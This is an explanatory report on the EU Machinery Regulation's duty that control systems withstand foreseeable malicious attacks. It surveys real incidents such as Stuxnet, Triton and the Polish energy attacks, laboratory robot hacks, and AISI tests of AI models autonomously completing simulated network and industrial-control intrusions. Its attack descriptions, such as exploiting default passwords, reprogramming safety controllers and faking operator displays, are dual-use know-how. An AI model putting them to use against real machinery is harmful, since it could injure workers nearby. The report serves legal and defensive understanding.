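# Protecting the control logic of machinery against foreseeable attack and adversarial input

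## What is the control logic of a machine, and what must it now withstand?

The control logic of a machine is the program, with its settings, that turns sensor signals and operators' commands into movement. It usually runs on industrial computers. Manufacturers now connect many of these to company networks and remote maintenance services, so a person far from the machine may be able to change how it moves. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is a product safety law that requires manufacturers, from 20 January 2027, to build control systems that can withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders that would lead to a hazardous situation. A hazardous situation is one that exposes a person to something that could injure them.

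Legally, machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that is powered by something other than human or animal effort. Presses, packaging lines, cranes and industrial robots qualify. Cars, farm tractors, aircraft and seagoing ships mostly fall under other laws.

### From sensor to movement

A cheese-slicing machine, for example, cuts blocks with a rotating knife behind a hinged guard. Its sensors include a light barrier that detects when a block has arrived and an encoder on the motor shaft that measures the knife's speed. Their signals go to a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a short cycle repeated many times a second. The outputs drive the actuators, which are the motors, valves and brakes that do the physical work. An operator panel supplies commands such as "start" and settings such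 as slice thickness.

All of this is the ordinary control program, which is meant to slice cheese well. Manufacturers do not normally rely on it to protect people, because it is long, changes often, and may contain mistakes that go unnoticed until the machine does something odd. They add safety functions to do that. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Examples are the emergency stop and stopping the knife when the guard opens.

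Safety functions traditionally run on separate hardware, such as a safety relay or a safety controller with duplicated circuits and constant self-tests. Many newer controllers run the ordinary program and the safety program in one housing. This saves wiring, but the two programs may then share a network connection and the software tool engineers use to load them, so an intruder who reaches one program is closer to reaching the other.

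### One guard interlock, step by step

For a movable guard like the one on the cheese slicer, the Regulation requires an interlocking device that prevents the hazardous functions from starting until the guard is closed and gives a stop command whenever the guard is no longer closed.

In a typical design, when the operator opens the guard, a switch on the frame breaks two separate circuits to the safety controller. If the controller loses either signal, it switches off the outputs that hold closed two contactors (heavy electrical switches) wired in series in the motor's supply. Springs then force both contactors open and the motor loses power. If the contacts of one have welded together, the other still cuts the supply. A small extra contact on each contactor signals to the controller whether that contactor opened, and if either did not, the controller blocks the next start.

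Current flows in this circuit only while everything is in order. A cut cable or a dead power supply therefore stops the machine, just as an open guard does. The Regulation requires interlocking guards to be designed so that the absence or failure of a component prevents starting or stops the hazardous functions. Engineers call the resulting condition the machine's safe state.

A heavy knife keeps moving after the power is cut. If it takes four seconds to run down and the operator can reach it in one, an interlock alone will not protect the operator. For such cases the Regulation also requires guard locking, which holds the guard shut until the danger has passed.

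The ordinary program plays no part in this. A motor without power does not turn, even if the program is still commanding full speed.

### What a performance level measures

Designers commonly use ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, to specify how dependable such an interlock must be. *New EU regulation forces manufacturers of mobile machinery to act*, by HMS Networks, lists it among the aids for manufacturers preparing declarations of conformity. The standard sorts safety functions into five performance levels by their rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to act when someone needs it. The levels range from a, with up to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, to e, with fewer than 10⁻⁷. Level d, a common requirement for guards on machines that can maim, runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

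At level d, one dangerous failure occurs every one to ten million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine running day and night would go about 114 to 1,140 years on average before its interlock failed dangerously. Among a thousand such machines at the weak end of that range, about nine interlocks would fail dangerously each year.

Engineers calculate the figure from the expected life of the components, the number of independent channels, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the chance that a single cause disables both channels. The figure covers random hardware faults, not mistakes in the specification or the safety program, which produce the same wrong result every time the same conditions arise. The standard deals with these systematic faults by prescribing how designers specify, review and test their work.

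Neither treatment covers an attacker. The arithmetic assumes that faults strike at random and mostly one at a time. An attacker who rewrites the safety program to ignore the guard switch disables both channels at once, can choose when to do it, and can do the same to every machine with the same weakness. Every contactor would still pass its test, and the certificate would still show level d. Standard-writers treat the two subjects in separate documents. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft European standard EN 50742, covers protection against corruption, which means accidental or intentional alteration of the hardware, software, data or communication on which a machine's safety depends. Its scope excludes the safety of control systems. The version of the scope posted by BSI, the British standards body, states the same limit in terms of "functional safety requirements". Functional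 safety is the discipline from which performance levels come.

### The Machinery Regulation and the Directive it replaces

Annex III of the Regulation sets out its mandatory health and safety provisions, called the essential requirements. A manufacturer shows that a machine meets them through a conformity assessment, then affixes the CE marking. By doing so, the manufacturer declares "on their sole responsibility" that the product meets the legal requirements, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *CE guide*.

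A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, the machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A notified body is an independent organisation with official authority to assess products before sale. Annex I lists the riskiest categories of machinery in two parts. The law requires a notified body for all machinery in Part A, and for machinery in Part B unless the manufacturer applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. When the Machinery Expert Group (2026), through which the European Commission consults national authorities and industry, met in April 2026, the EU had not yet cited any harmonised standards under the new Regulation.

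The Regulation entered into force in July 2023, but manufacturers need not apply it until 20 January 2027, a date set by a corrigendum of 4 July 2023. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) explains in *The new European Machinery Regulation* that manufacturers continue to place machines on the market under the old Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027. There is no transitional period, so two identical machines placed on the market a day apart can fall under different laws.

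That old law, Directive 2006/42/EC, already required control systems to withstand the intended operating stresses and external influences, and required that hardware and software faults, errors in the logic and foreseeable human error not lead to hazardous situations. It did not mention malicious attempts. A lawyer could have argued that a deliberate attack was one more external influence. *The Regulation of Machinery Products increases focus on cybersecurity* (2023), an article published by the Swedish research institute RISE shortly before the Regulation was adopted, is consistent with that view. It lists the change to the section on control systems as a clarification, and only the section on tampering as new. The European Union justified the reform in stronger terms. Recital 12 of the Regulation cites a Commission report of February 2020 that found gaps in existing product safety law,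 including the Directive, on artificial intelligence, connected devices and robotics. On either view, the Directive had no counterpart to the detailed duties on corruption that follow.

### Protection against corruption: Annex III, section 1.1.9

Section 1.1.9 first requires that connecting another device to the machine not lead to a hazardous situation, whether through a feature of the connected device or through a remote device that communicates with the machine. On the cheese slicer, this covers both a technician's laptop in the service port and a maintenance server in another country. The rule has no exception for compromised devices, so the manufacturer has to consider what happens when the laptop carries malicious software.

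The section also covers hardware that transmits signals or data and is relevant to connecting to or accessing critical software, meaning software on which the machine's compliance with the essential requirements depends. Manufacturers must design this hardware, such as the service port or a network card, with adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in that hardware.

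The manufacturer must identify which software and data are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against both accidental and intentional corruption. The program that reads the guard switch is plainly critical. A table of slice thicknesses probably is not, but a table of maximum knife speeds may well be, because a knife that turns too fast can break up. Much of the later work depends on which items the manufacturer identifies as critical.

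The last two duties concern the machine's own state. The machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and be able to provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of interventions in the software and of modifications to the installed software or its configuration. This record is useful to an assessor because it covers both authorised updates and break-ins, so the two can be compared.

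The whole section covers accidents as well as attacks, so a technician who loads last year's safety program by mistake has corrupted the machine, just as an intruder would have. The section gives no measure of "adequately"; the draft standard EN 50742 is meant to provide one.

Section 1.1.9 protects hardware, software and data from alteration. But someone can mislead a learned component (a part whose behaviour comes from training on data) without altering any of these, by showing its camera a crafted pattern. If the law covers that case, it does so mainly through the section on control systems.

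### Control systems: Annex III, section 1.2.1

This section begins with a general duty on manufacturers to design and construct control systems so as to prevent hazardous situations, followed by six more specific points. Point (f), on logs, belongs with the evidence that an assessor can ask for. The other five are easiest to read side by side.

| Point | What the control system faces | What the manufacturer must achieve |
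|---|---|---|
| (a) | Operating stresses and external influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts | The system can withstand them, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks |
| (b) | A fault in the hardware or the logic | No hazardous situation |
| (c) | An error in the control system logic | No hazardous situation |
| (d) | Changes to settings or rules by the machine or its operators | Limits for the safety functions, and no change that could lead to a hazardous situation |
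| (e) | Reasonably foreseeable human error during operation | No hazardous situation |

Points (b) and (c) look alike, but one sensible way to separate them is to read a fault as a defect that develops in a sound system, such as a failed memory cell, and an error as a defect present from the start, such as a comparison the programmer wrote backwards.

As the table shows, the Regulation requires a result for faults, errors and human mistakes, without any condition about circumstances. Point (a) requires a capacity to withstand, and then qualifies it. The difference matters because many attacks exploit an error in the software. If an intruder uses such an error to make the knife turn with the guard open, the manufacturer may be able to avoid liability under point (a) by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the attack, yet still be liable for the error under point (c). The manufacturer could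 reply that point (c), like most of the essential requirements, applies only where the hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations", so foreseeability matters there too. Annex III exempts the principles of safety integration, the marking of machines and the instructions for use from this limit, but not the section on control systems. Both arguments are reasonable, and the wording does not settle the matter.

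Point (a) centres on "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The meanings of "reasonably foreseeable" and "third parties" need separate discussion. Three other parts of the sentence determine how much a manufacturer must achieve when an attempt falls within that phrase.

#### "Withstand"

Article 3, which contains the Regulation's main definitions, does not define "withstand". Elsewhere, Annex III uses the word in a mechanical sense, requiring seat mountings to withstand the stresses on them and control devices to withstand foreseeable forces. A seat mounting that gives way has not withstood the stress, even if it gives way gently. If "withstand" had the same meaning in point (a), a control system would have to keep working through an attack, and one that shut down would fail the requirement.

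The surrounding provisions make it hard to read this as a duty to keep the machine running during an attack. The general duty at the head of section 1.2.1 is to prevent hazardous situations, and it does not mention continued operation. Under the rules on guards and protective devices, stopping is the correct response to a failed component. Section 1.2.6 accepts that the power supply or network connection may fail, and requires only that neither the interruption nor the return of the connection lead to a hazardous situation. It would be strange if the machine were allowed to stop when a forklift cut its network cable but not when a vandal did. The better reading is that people must stay safe during an attack, so the safety functions must act or the machine must reach its safe state, even if production stops.

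According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a seller of CE-marking software, the Machinery Expert Group endorsed a chapter of the official guide on 5 November 2026. The chapter covers section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, and the Commission has released it as a temporary and partial publication. The guide will not be binding and its wording may still change, so a dispute over "withstand" would have to be settled from the text of Annex III.

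#### "Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks"

This phrase can determine both whether a manufacturer has to do anything about an influence and how much it has to do. A bench drill with a simple switch and no data connection offers an outsider almost nothing to attack, so there may be little to withstand. A robot that takes commands from a remote maintenance server has much more to withstand, because many people could try to reach it and a wrong movement could kill.

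The "circumstances" include where the machine stands and what it connects to, while the "risks" include how badly it can injure someone. A machine whose motor is too weak to hurt anybody poses little problem under point (a), even if its network protection is poor. A designer therefore benefits from following the order of priority in Annex III, which is to eliminate the hazard where possible and only then add protective measures.

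The phrase does not leave the matter to the manufacturer's discretion. Recital 32 describes a risk assessment in which the manufacturer determines which requirements apply and which measures they call for, so a conclusion of "not appropriate here" needs reasons. Under Annex III, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the manufacturer must still approach it as far as possible.

#### "Leading to a hazardous situation"

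These words make sense only as a description of what the attempt would cause if nothing stopped it, because a control system that lets an attempt lead to a hazardous situation has already failed to withstand it. In practice, the manufacturer can apply them by imagining that the attack succeeds against an unprotected machine and asking whether someone could be hurt.

Many attacks are out of scope here because they harm the owner without necessarily exposing anyone to injury. Examples are stealing the cheese recipes, reading production figures and locking the operator panel for ransom. An attack that wrecks the machine in an empty hall is harder to classify. A "hazardous situation" usually involves a person, but Article 1 of the Regulation also names the protection of property as an aim "where appropriate". A manufacturer would also be unwise to assume that the hall will always be empty.

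### Why a stopped machine can comply

Recital 25, which explains why the Regulation addresses malicious third parties, supports this narrow focus. Under the recital, manufacturers should take proportionate measures that are "limited to the protection of the safety of the product". A recital cannot override the law's provisions, but it guides their interpretation, and this one supports the same reading as point (a). The recital adds that other EU cybersecurity laws may apply to the same machine, so an owner's interest in keeping the factory running can still be protected, though largely outside this Regulation.

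Three attacks on the cheese slicer show what point (a) requires. In one, an intruder floods the factory network with traffic until the controller loses contact with the operator panel. The machine stops and stays stopped, and the dairy loses a day's output. Under point (a), the control system has withstood the attempt.

In another case, the intruder alters the ordinary program so that the knife runs at twice its normal speed. The interlock still cuts the power when the guard opens, so nobody can touch a turning knife. Whether the machine complies now depends on whether the knife can break apart at that speed and whether the guard would contain the pieces. If the knife can break apart and the guard would not contain it, the manufacturer needs a further safety function that limits the speed and that the intruder cannot reach.

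In the last attack, the intruder changes the safety program so that it no longer responds to the guard switch. Unlike the other two, this attack does not reduce output. The owner notices nothing, and the next person to open the guard reaches towards a spinning blade. Point (a) is meant to prevent this attack.

Stopping is not always safe, however. Section 1.2.1 also requires that no moving part, and no piece held by the machine, should fall or be ejected. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power goes, so its safe state has to keep the magnet energised. An attacker who can cut the supply can therefore injure people. The machine also must not start unexpectedly when the connection returns.

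An attacker who can trip the guard circuit twenty times in a shift gives staff a strong motive to tape the switch down. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to make guards and protective devices that are not easy to bypass. A design that stops the machine at every disturbance satisfies point (a) on paper, but if it stops often enough, staff may disable the protection themselves.

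## Have attackers reached the control and safety logic of machines?

Attackers have altered both ordinary control programs and safety programs, but the well-documented cases come from energy sites and process plants rather than factory floors. The real case closest to the intruder who disables the cheese slicer's interlock is Triton, malware that reached the safety controllers of an oil refinery in 2017. For robots and similar machines, much of the public evidence comes from researchers attacking their own equipment in laboratories. Evaluators have recently begun to test whether AI systems can attack simulated networks on their own.

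### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet malware in 2010, after it had attacked programmable logic controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, quotes the researcher Jeremy Epstein as dating the attack to 2009.

The control network at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no direct connection to the internet, so the Stuxnet malware probably came in on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It spread until it found controllers with the configuration its makers were targeting. It then changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges and showed operators readings recorded during normal running, so nothing looked wrong. Analysts at the security company Symantec and the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner worked this out mainly by taking the code apart. Iran never published a full account of the damage,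 and the often-repeated figure of about a thousand wrecked centrifuges is an outside estimate.

The false readings matter for any machine with an operator panel, because people rely partly on the panel to decide whether the machine is safe to approach.

### Triton

A refinery has separate safety controllers that shut the process down when, for instance, pressure passes a limit. They serve the same purpose as the guard interlock on the cheese slicer. Triton is malware written for one such system, Schneider Electric's Triconex. A technical analysis by samvartaka (2018) describes it as the first publicly known malware to target industrial safety controllers. It installs a passive backdoor, which is hidden access that does nothing until the attacker uses it.

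The attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation, the computer on which engineers write and load the safety program, and used it to reprogram the controllers, according to the security company FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017). Dark Reading, whose account follows a later US indictment, reports that some controllers accepted new code only after someone turned a physical key to a "program" position. The attackers chose a controller that was already in that position, on equipment that recovered sulphur and managed burners.

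Two emergency shutdowns followed. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and others hacked the refinery between May and September 2017. They allegedly wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal, which could have injured people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault and the safety system stopped the refinery. An indictment is only an allegation, so the identity of the attackers is less certain than the technical account.

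The safety system "withstood" this attack twice, if a safe stop is enough to count. But the intruders had already loaded their code into a safety controller, and according to the indictment, a fault in that code triggered the shutdowns. Better-written code might have gone unnoticed. A stop that looks like an ordinary fault protects people that day but leaves the attacker in place. Dark Reading reports that several weeks after the first shutdown, the intruders were still in the refinery's network, installing software to harvest passwords.

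FireEye later found the same attacker at a second critical infrastructure site. The indictment also describes failed attempts in 2018 to break into the computers of a US company that owned similar refineries. In March 2022 the FBI warned, in a notice published by its internet crime centre, IC3, that the Russian institute was still targeting energy companies around the world.

### The Norwegian dam

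On 7 April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). Nobody was hurt. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) reports that the river below could take the extra water, and that preliminary findings pointed to a weak password on the web page that controlled the valve. The owner noticed the abnormal flow and reported it to the Norwegian authorities three days later.

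That August, Beate Gangaas, head of Norway's security police, publicly attributed the attack to pro-Russian hackers. A year later, Fortune (2026) described their involvement as "likely".

According to these accounts, the intruders did not need to change any software. They logged in and gave a command the system was built to carry out. A designer who considers only attacks that alter programs would miss this case, although point (a) is not limited to such attacks.

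### The Polish energy sites

The attacks of 29 December 2025 in Poland are much better documented, because CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, examined the damaged equipment and published two reports. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

The intruders got into the farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. At most of the farms, the intruders loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that the grid operator uses to supervise the site, and the controllers then restarted repeatedly. Some of these controllers could check the digital signature on new software, but nobody had turned the check on. In two cases, the intruders also disabled protection relays,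 which detect and isolate electrical faults.

Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat and power plant, security software blocked malware meant to erase the computers.

A smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska (2026) investigated that attack for more than three months and published its findings in August 2026. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders from a wind farm's firewall to its mobile router, and from there into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach remote sites. A configuration error allowed any device on that network to connect to any other. One of them, a controller at the heating plant, still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's control network.

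The intruders explored that network for about a week. On the morning of the attack, according to plant staff, they put several controllers in stop mode and locked them with a password, so nobody could restart them or change their programs. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators got the plant running again quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

Someone with that much access could probably have changed the programs as well. CERT Polska also found connections to two drives, which set the speed of electric motors, but could not determine what the intruders did there. The intruders failed to reach some other drives, most likely because they had not explored the network thoroughly.

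The plant at first blamed a contractor, because maintenance work was under way that morning, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. The staff had reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but also erased the controllers' logs.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the attack to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group.

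### Process plants and machines

Some of these incidents involved machinery in the Regulation's literal sense, since centrifuges, steam turbines and motor-driven valves all have moving parts and an external source of power. But the Regulation excludes certain machinery in nuclear installations, and at the refinery and the dam the danger came from the process (pressure, heat, toxic gas, released water), not from a moving part that could strike or crush someone. The Polish turbine is the closest match. Intruders stopped it, and a stop is acceptable under point (a) as long as nobody is put in danger.

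None of these incidents involved a press, a crane, a packaging line or an industrial robot. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) mentions a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace, but the target was again a process rather than a machine. It also cites US figures for 2015, when 22 of 295 reported incidents at industrial sites reached critical control systems.

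One claimed attack would count if confirmed. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked the Khuzestan Steel works in Iran, and released video of production equipment spilling molten metal and starting a fire. The company said it had prevented damage to its production lines, so only the group's claim links the fire to an attack.

One disputed case does not show that attacks on factory machines are rare. The Polish heating plant nearly recorded a deliberate attack as a contractor's error, even though a national response team was taking an interest. A packaging company whose machine stops or jerks for no clear reason will call a service engineer, who will probably reload the program and leave. Quarta and colleagues also surveyed 50 robot specialists, of whom 20 answered. About three quarters of those 20 had never had a professional security assessment, and more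 than half did not regard a cyberattack as a realistic threat. The sample is small and dates from 2017, but sites like these would be unlikely to recognise an attack.

### Laboratory attacks on robots

Researchers can show what an attacker with time and a copy of the machine to practise on could do to it, but not that anyone would make the effort.

Quarta and colleagues tested attacks on an ABB robot arm with a widely used controller, set up in a safety cage. The set-up cost about $75,000. They assumed an attacker who could reach the controller over a network but had no valid password. Flaws in the software let them get past the login and run their own code on the controller's main computer. From there they could also replace the software on the teach pendant, the handheld panel an operator uses to program and move the robot. They reported the flaws to ABB, which fixed most of them.

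They then tried to undermine three things that a robot's users rely on. To reduce the robot's accuracy, they halved one tuning value for one joint, which made the arm stray from its programmed straight line by less than 2 mm. An error that small is hard to see but can ruin the workpiece, depending on the job.

They changed the text on the teach pendant to endanger the operator. The pendant showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off while it was in automatic mode with its motors on. Someone who trusted the display could have walked up to an arm that the attacker could move. False readings also misled the operators at Natanz, but here the person misled could be standing next to the machine.

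Finally, they prepared settings meant to drive the joints beyond their limits and wreck the arm. They wrote these to the controller but did not start the robot, because they could not afford to destroy it. A technician who normally operated the robot confirmed from the settings that they would be destructive. This result is therefore an expert's judgement, unlike the other two, which were measured or demonstrated.

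None of the three attacks reprogrammed the robot's safety board. On this model, the board was mostly relays and fixed circuits, which users could not program, and the emergency stop was wired to it. The stop button should still have worked during the attack on the display, but the operator would have had no reason to press it. Triton is more direct evidence for safety controllers that run on software.

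Cobots, robots that work beside people without a cage, depend more on software. On ABB's YuMi, operators switch between manual and automatic mode on a screen, whereas the caged robot has a key switch. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they read its software and found signs that an attacker could change the mode unnoticed. If so, an operator who had put the cobot in manual mode could be working within reach of an arm moving at full speed.

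A later paper, *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019), presents Akerbeltz, a prototype that locks and encrypts cobots from a different manufacturer, Universal Robots. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) returns to Akerbeltz and reports that the manufacturer's representatives defended the robot as "designed to be open". It also describes security tests of arms from ABB and KUKA and of mobile robots in healthcare. Like other ransom attacks, Akerbeltz would mostly fall outside point (a), but the access it needed matters for safety because an intruder who can lock the controller may well be able to change how the arm moves.

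*Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes a test attack on an installation of several robots and their control computers. The robots used ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. The testers achieved most of their goals, even against computers with some extra hardening, by exploiting unpatched systems, poor security practices and previously unknown flaws. Robots with a dedicated protection product resisted direct attacks, but the product came from Alias Robotics, the security company where the study's lead author worked, so this result needs independent confirmation.

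In their laboratory work, Quarta and colleagues also noted that robot makers often service their products over private mobile networks, and warned that a badly configured network could let every customer's factory connect to every other. Eight years later, the intruders in Poland used the same kind of error to cross from a wind farm to a heating plant. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to take this route.

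### Attacks run by AI systems

All the attacks described so far needed people with some skill, and some needed a great deal. Evaluators now measure how much of that work an AI system can do without help.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built simulated company networks to test advanced AI models. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, made by Anthropic, was the first to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

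AISI also has a simulated attack on industrial control systems called "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as having seven steps. In April the model failed it every time. AISI cautioned that these failures were little evidence of how well the model could attack controllers, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network.

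A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

These tests make the attacker's job easier than usual. The model starts with access to the network, the networks are small, nobody is defending them, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system. With only ten attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could also be partly due to chance.

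*RangeFactory* (2026) describes a method for automatically generating simulated networks, which its developers used to build 1,148 of them. The leading AI agents were much better at breaking into a first computer than at moving from one part of a network to the next. The Polish attack depended on the second skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newer model succeeded in all of the firm's individual network attack exercises, but not against fully hardened targets.

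Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* says that the company's AI agent solved 32 of 34 competition puzzles about the security of industrial control systems within 24 hours, with no human help. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and each puzzle isolates one problem that an attacker would have to find among many.

None of these tests involved a physical machine or an attempt to injure someone, so they are evidence only about the steps that lead to a controller. Those steps still matter to a machine builder. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested afterwards exceeded that trend. The simulations also had no defenders, but that matters less for industrial sites than it would for a bank. A weak password apparently protected the Norwegian valve, and the controller that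 led into the Polish heating plant still had its default password.

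## When is a malicious attempt "reasonably foreseeable"?

The most plausible reading is that an attempt is "reasonably foreseeable" if a competent manufacturer, on the day it places the machine on the market, could expect someone with ordinary skill and means to try it. This is an interpretation, because the Regulation defines neither "reasonably foreseeable" nor "third parties". On a narrow reading, the maker of the cheese slicer has to prepare for someone trying factory passwords, while on a wide one it also has to prepare for a state-backed team like the one accused of the Triton attack.

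### What the definition of misuse can settle

The Regulation does define one related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as use of a machine in a way not intended in the instructions but which "may result from readily predictable human behaviour".

It is reasonably foreseeable that a worker will tape down the guard switch. Waiting for the knife to stop makes every cleaning slower, and any designer who has watched a shift in a dairy can predict that workers will try to avoid the wait. The machine creates the motive, so the designer can remove it, for instance by adding a slow mode for cleaning. Once the guard no longer delays workers, they have no reason to look for another way round it. Workers in other dairies behave in much the same way, so accident records from existing machines are a fair guide to how people will use a new one.

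Unlike someone who defeats a guard with tape, an attacker usually has a motive unrelated to how the machine is built. If the manufacturer closes the service port, the attacker may try the technician's laptop instead, so the defence changes the behaviour the designer is trying to predict. Records of past attacks show what worked against past defences. A flaw in a controller can also defeat every guard connected to that model, whereas tape defeats only one.

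A manufacturer's lawyer could still argue that the definition applies, because words repeated within one annex normally keep their meaning. The manufacturer would then have to protect only against "readily predictable" attacks, which is a low bar. The counterargument is that the definition explains the whole term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and an intruder who rewrites a safety program is hardly using the machine at all.

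Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) takes a third view, that reasonably foreseeable misuse "will explicitly include malicious third-party actions". The Regulation's wording does not support this. Point (a) of section 1.2.1 gives malicious attempts as an example of an external influence, and the definition of misuse does not mention them. Manufacturers must take foreseeable misuse into account throughout the design and in the instructions, so if attacks were a kind of misuse, these duties would cover attacks too.

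The definition is more useful for predicting the buyer's behaviour. Buyers leave factory passwords in place, as some did at the Polish energy sites, and they connect machines to networks that the instructions forbid. Both are readily predictable, so a manufacturer that relied on an instruction buyers commonly ignore would have a weak defence. If the buyer's carelessness counts as foreseeable, the remaining question is whether somebody would exploit it.

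### Who counts as a third party

In contract law, a third party is anyone outside the contract, which here would be the sale of the machine. On that reading, the buyer's own staff might not count as third parties. Another reading is that a third party is anyone who interferes with the machine without permission. The Regulation's text does not expressly support either reading.

An outsider with no connection to the factory is a third party on both readings. So is a former employee, although the machine may still accept their login. In 2000, a man who had worked for the firm that installed a sewage control system in Queensland, Australia, used radio equipment to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. A manufacturer can foresee that owners forget to cancel access. If every technician shares one password, the owner cannot withdraw it from only one of them. UNM's *Guide Cybersécurité des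 machines* (2025), by experts from two French standards committees, refers machine builders to the rules of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Under these rules, generic accounts should be rare and the owner should be able to link each one to a limited number of people.

Maintenance contractors are harder to classify. Annex III defines operators broadly, to include people who install, adjust, maintain, clean or repair a machine. A contractor who makes an honest mistake is therefore an operator, and the rules on human error are the natural ones to apply. A contractor who deliberately disables the interlock has exceeded any permission and is neither the buyer nor the seller, so is a third party on both readings. More often the contractor is a victim, because an intruder is using the contractor's laptop or login. The intruder is then the third party, and the rule in section 1.1.9 on connected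 devices also applies.

Suppose one of the dairy's own operators sabotages the slicer to injure a colleague. On the contract reading, this operator may not be a third party. The English version of point (a) covers "intended and unintended" external influences, which a reader could take to mean intended by the manufacturer. The French version, which UNM reproduces, has "volontaires et involontaires" (deliberate and not deliberate). The EU's Court of Justice treats all language versions as equally authentic, and the French one makes it fairly clear that point (a) covers deliberate interference. Malicious attempts from third parties are then only one example of what it covers, and sabotage by an employee can fall under the general words, provided it is "external" to the control system.

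Section 1.1.9 is clearer because it requires protection against intentional corruption regardless of who is responsible, so it covers an operator who alters the safety program. An operator who presses "start" with a colleague inside the guard has not corrupted anything, and other parts of Annex III, such as the rules on starting, deal with that danger.

The last case is a supplier whose update carries an intruder's code. The supplier means no harm, so the intruder is the third party. Under recital 33 of the European Union's Regulation, manufacturers should assess the interactions between a machine's components, so it is difficult for them to excuse a flaw because it came from a bought part. How far up the supply chain they must look is unclear. A maker of cheese slicers could not find malicious circuitry hidden in a chip, and the "proportionate measures" of recital 25 suggest that it need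 not try. Checking that an update really comes from the supplier is much less demanding.

For most designs, the choice between the two readings matters mainly for people with permission to stand next to the machine. A controller can check whether a login is valid, but not who is using it. If no remote login can change the interlock, the slicer is protected against remote attacks by a stranger, a former employee or a dishonest contractor.

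### The Commission's guide

The Commission's guide to the Regulation is the document most likely to settle these questions in practice. The editorial group that drafts it includes national authorities, industry, trade unions, consumer representatives, notified bodies and the European standards organisations, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (2025). Orgalim, an association of Europe's technology industries, leads the 33-member subgroup on protection against corruption.

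The subgroup had hoped to finish by the end of February 2026. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) listed the part on section 1.1.9 as ready. It listed the part on section 1.2.1, which has to explain "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", as still under discussion.

A draft chapter combining both parts appeared on 19 October 2026. The Machinery Expert Group endorsed it on 5 November, but it remains provisional and non-binding. IBF Solutions' news page lists the provisions the chapter covers, but not how it interprets "reasonably foreseeable" or "third parties". The interpretations in this section are based on the Regulation's text, and the chapter may differ on some of them.

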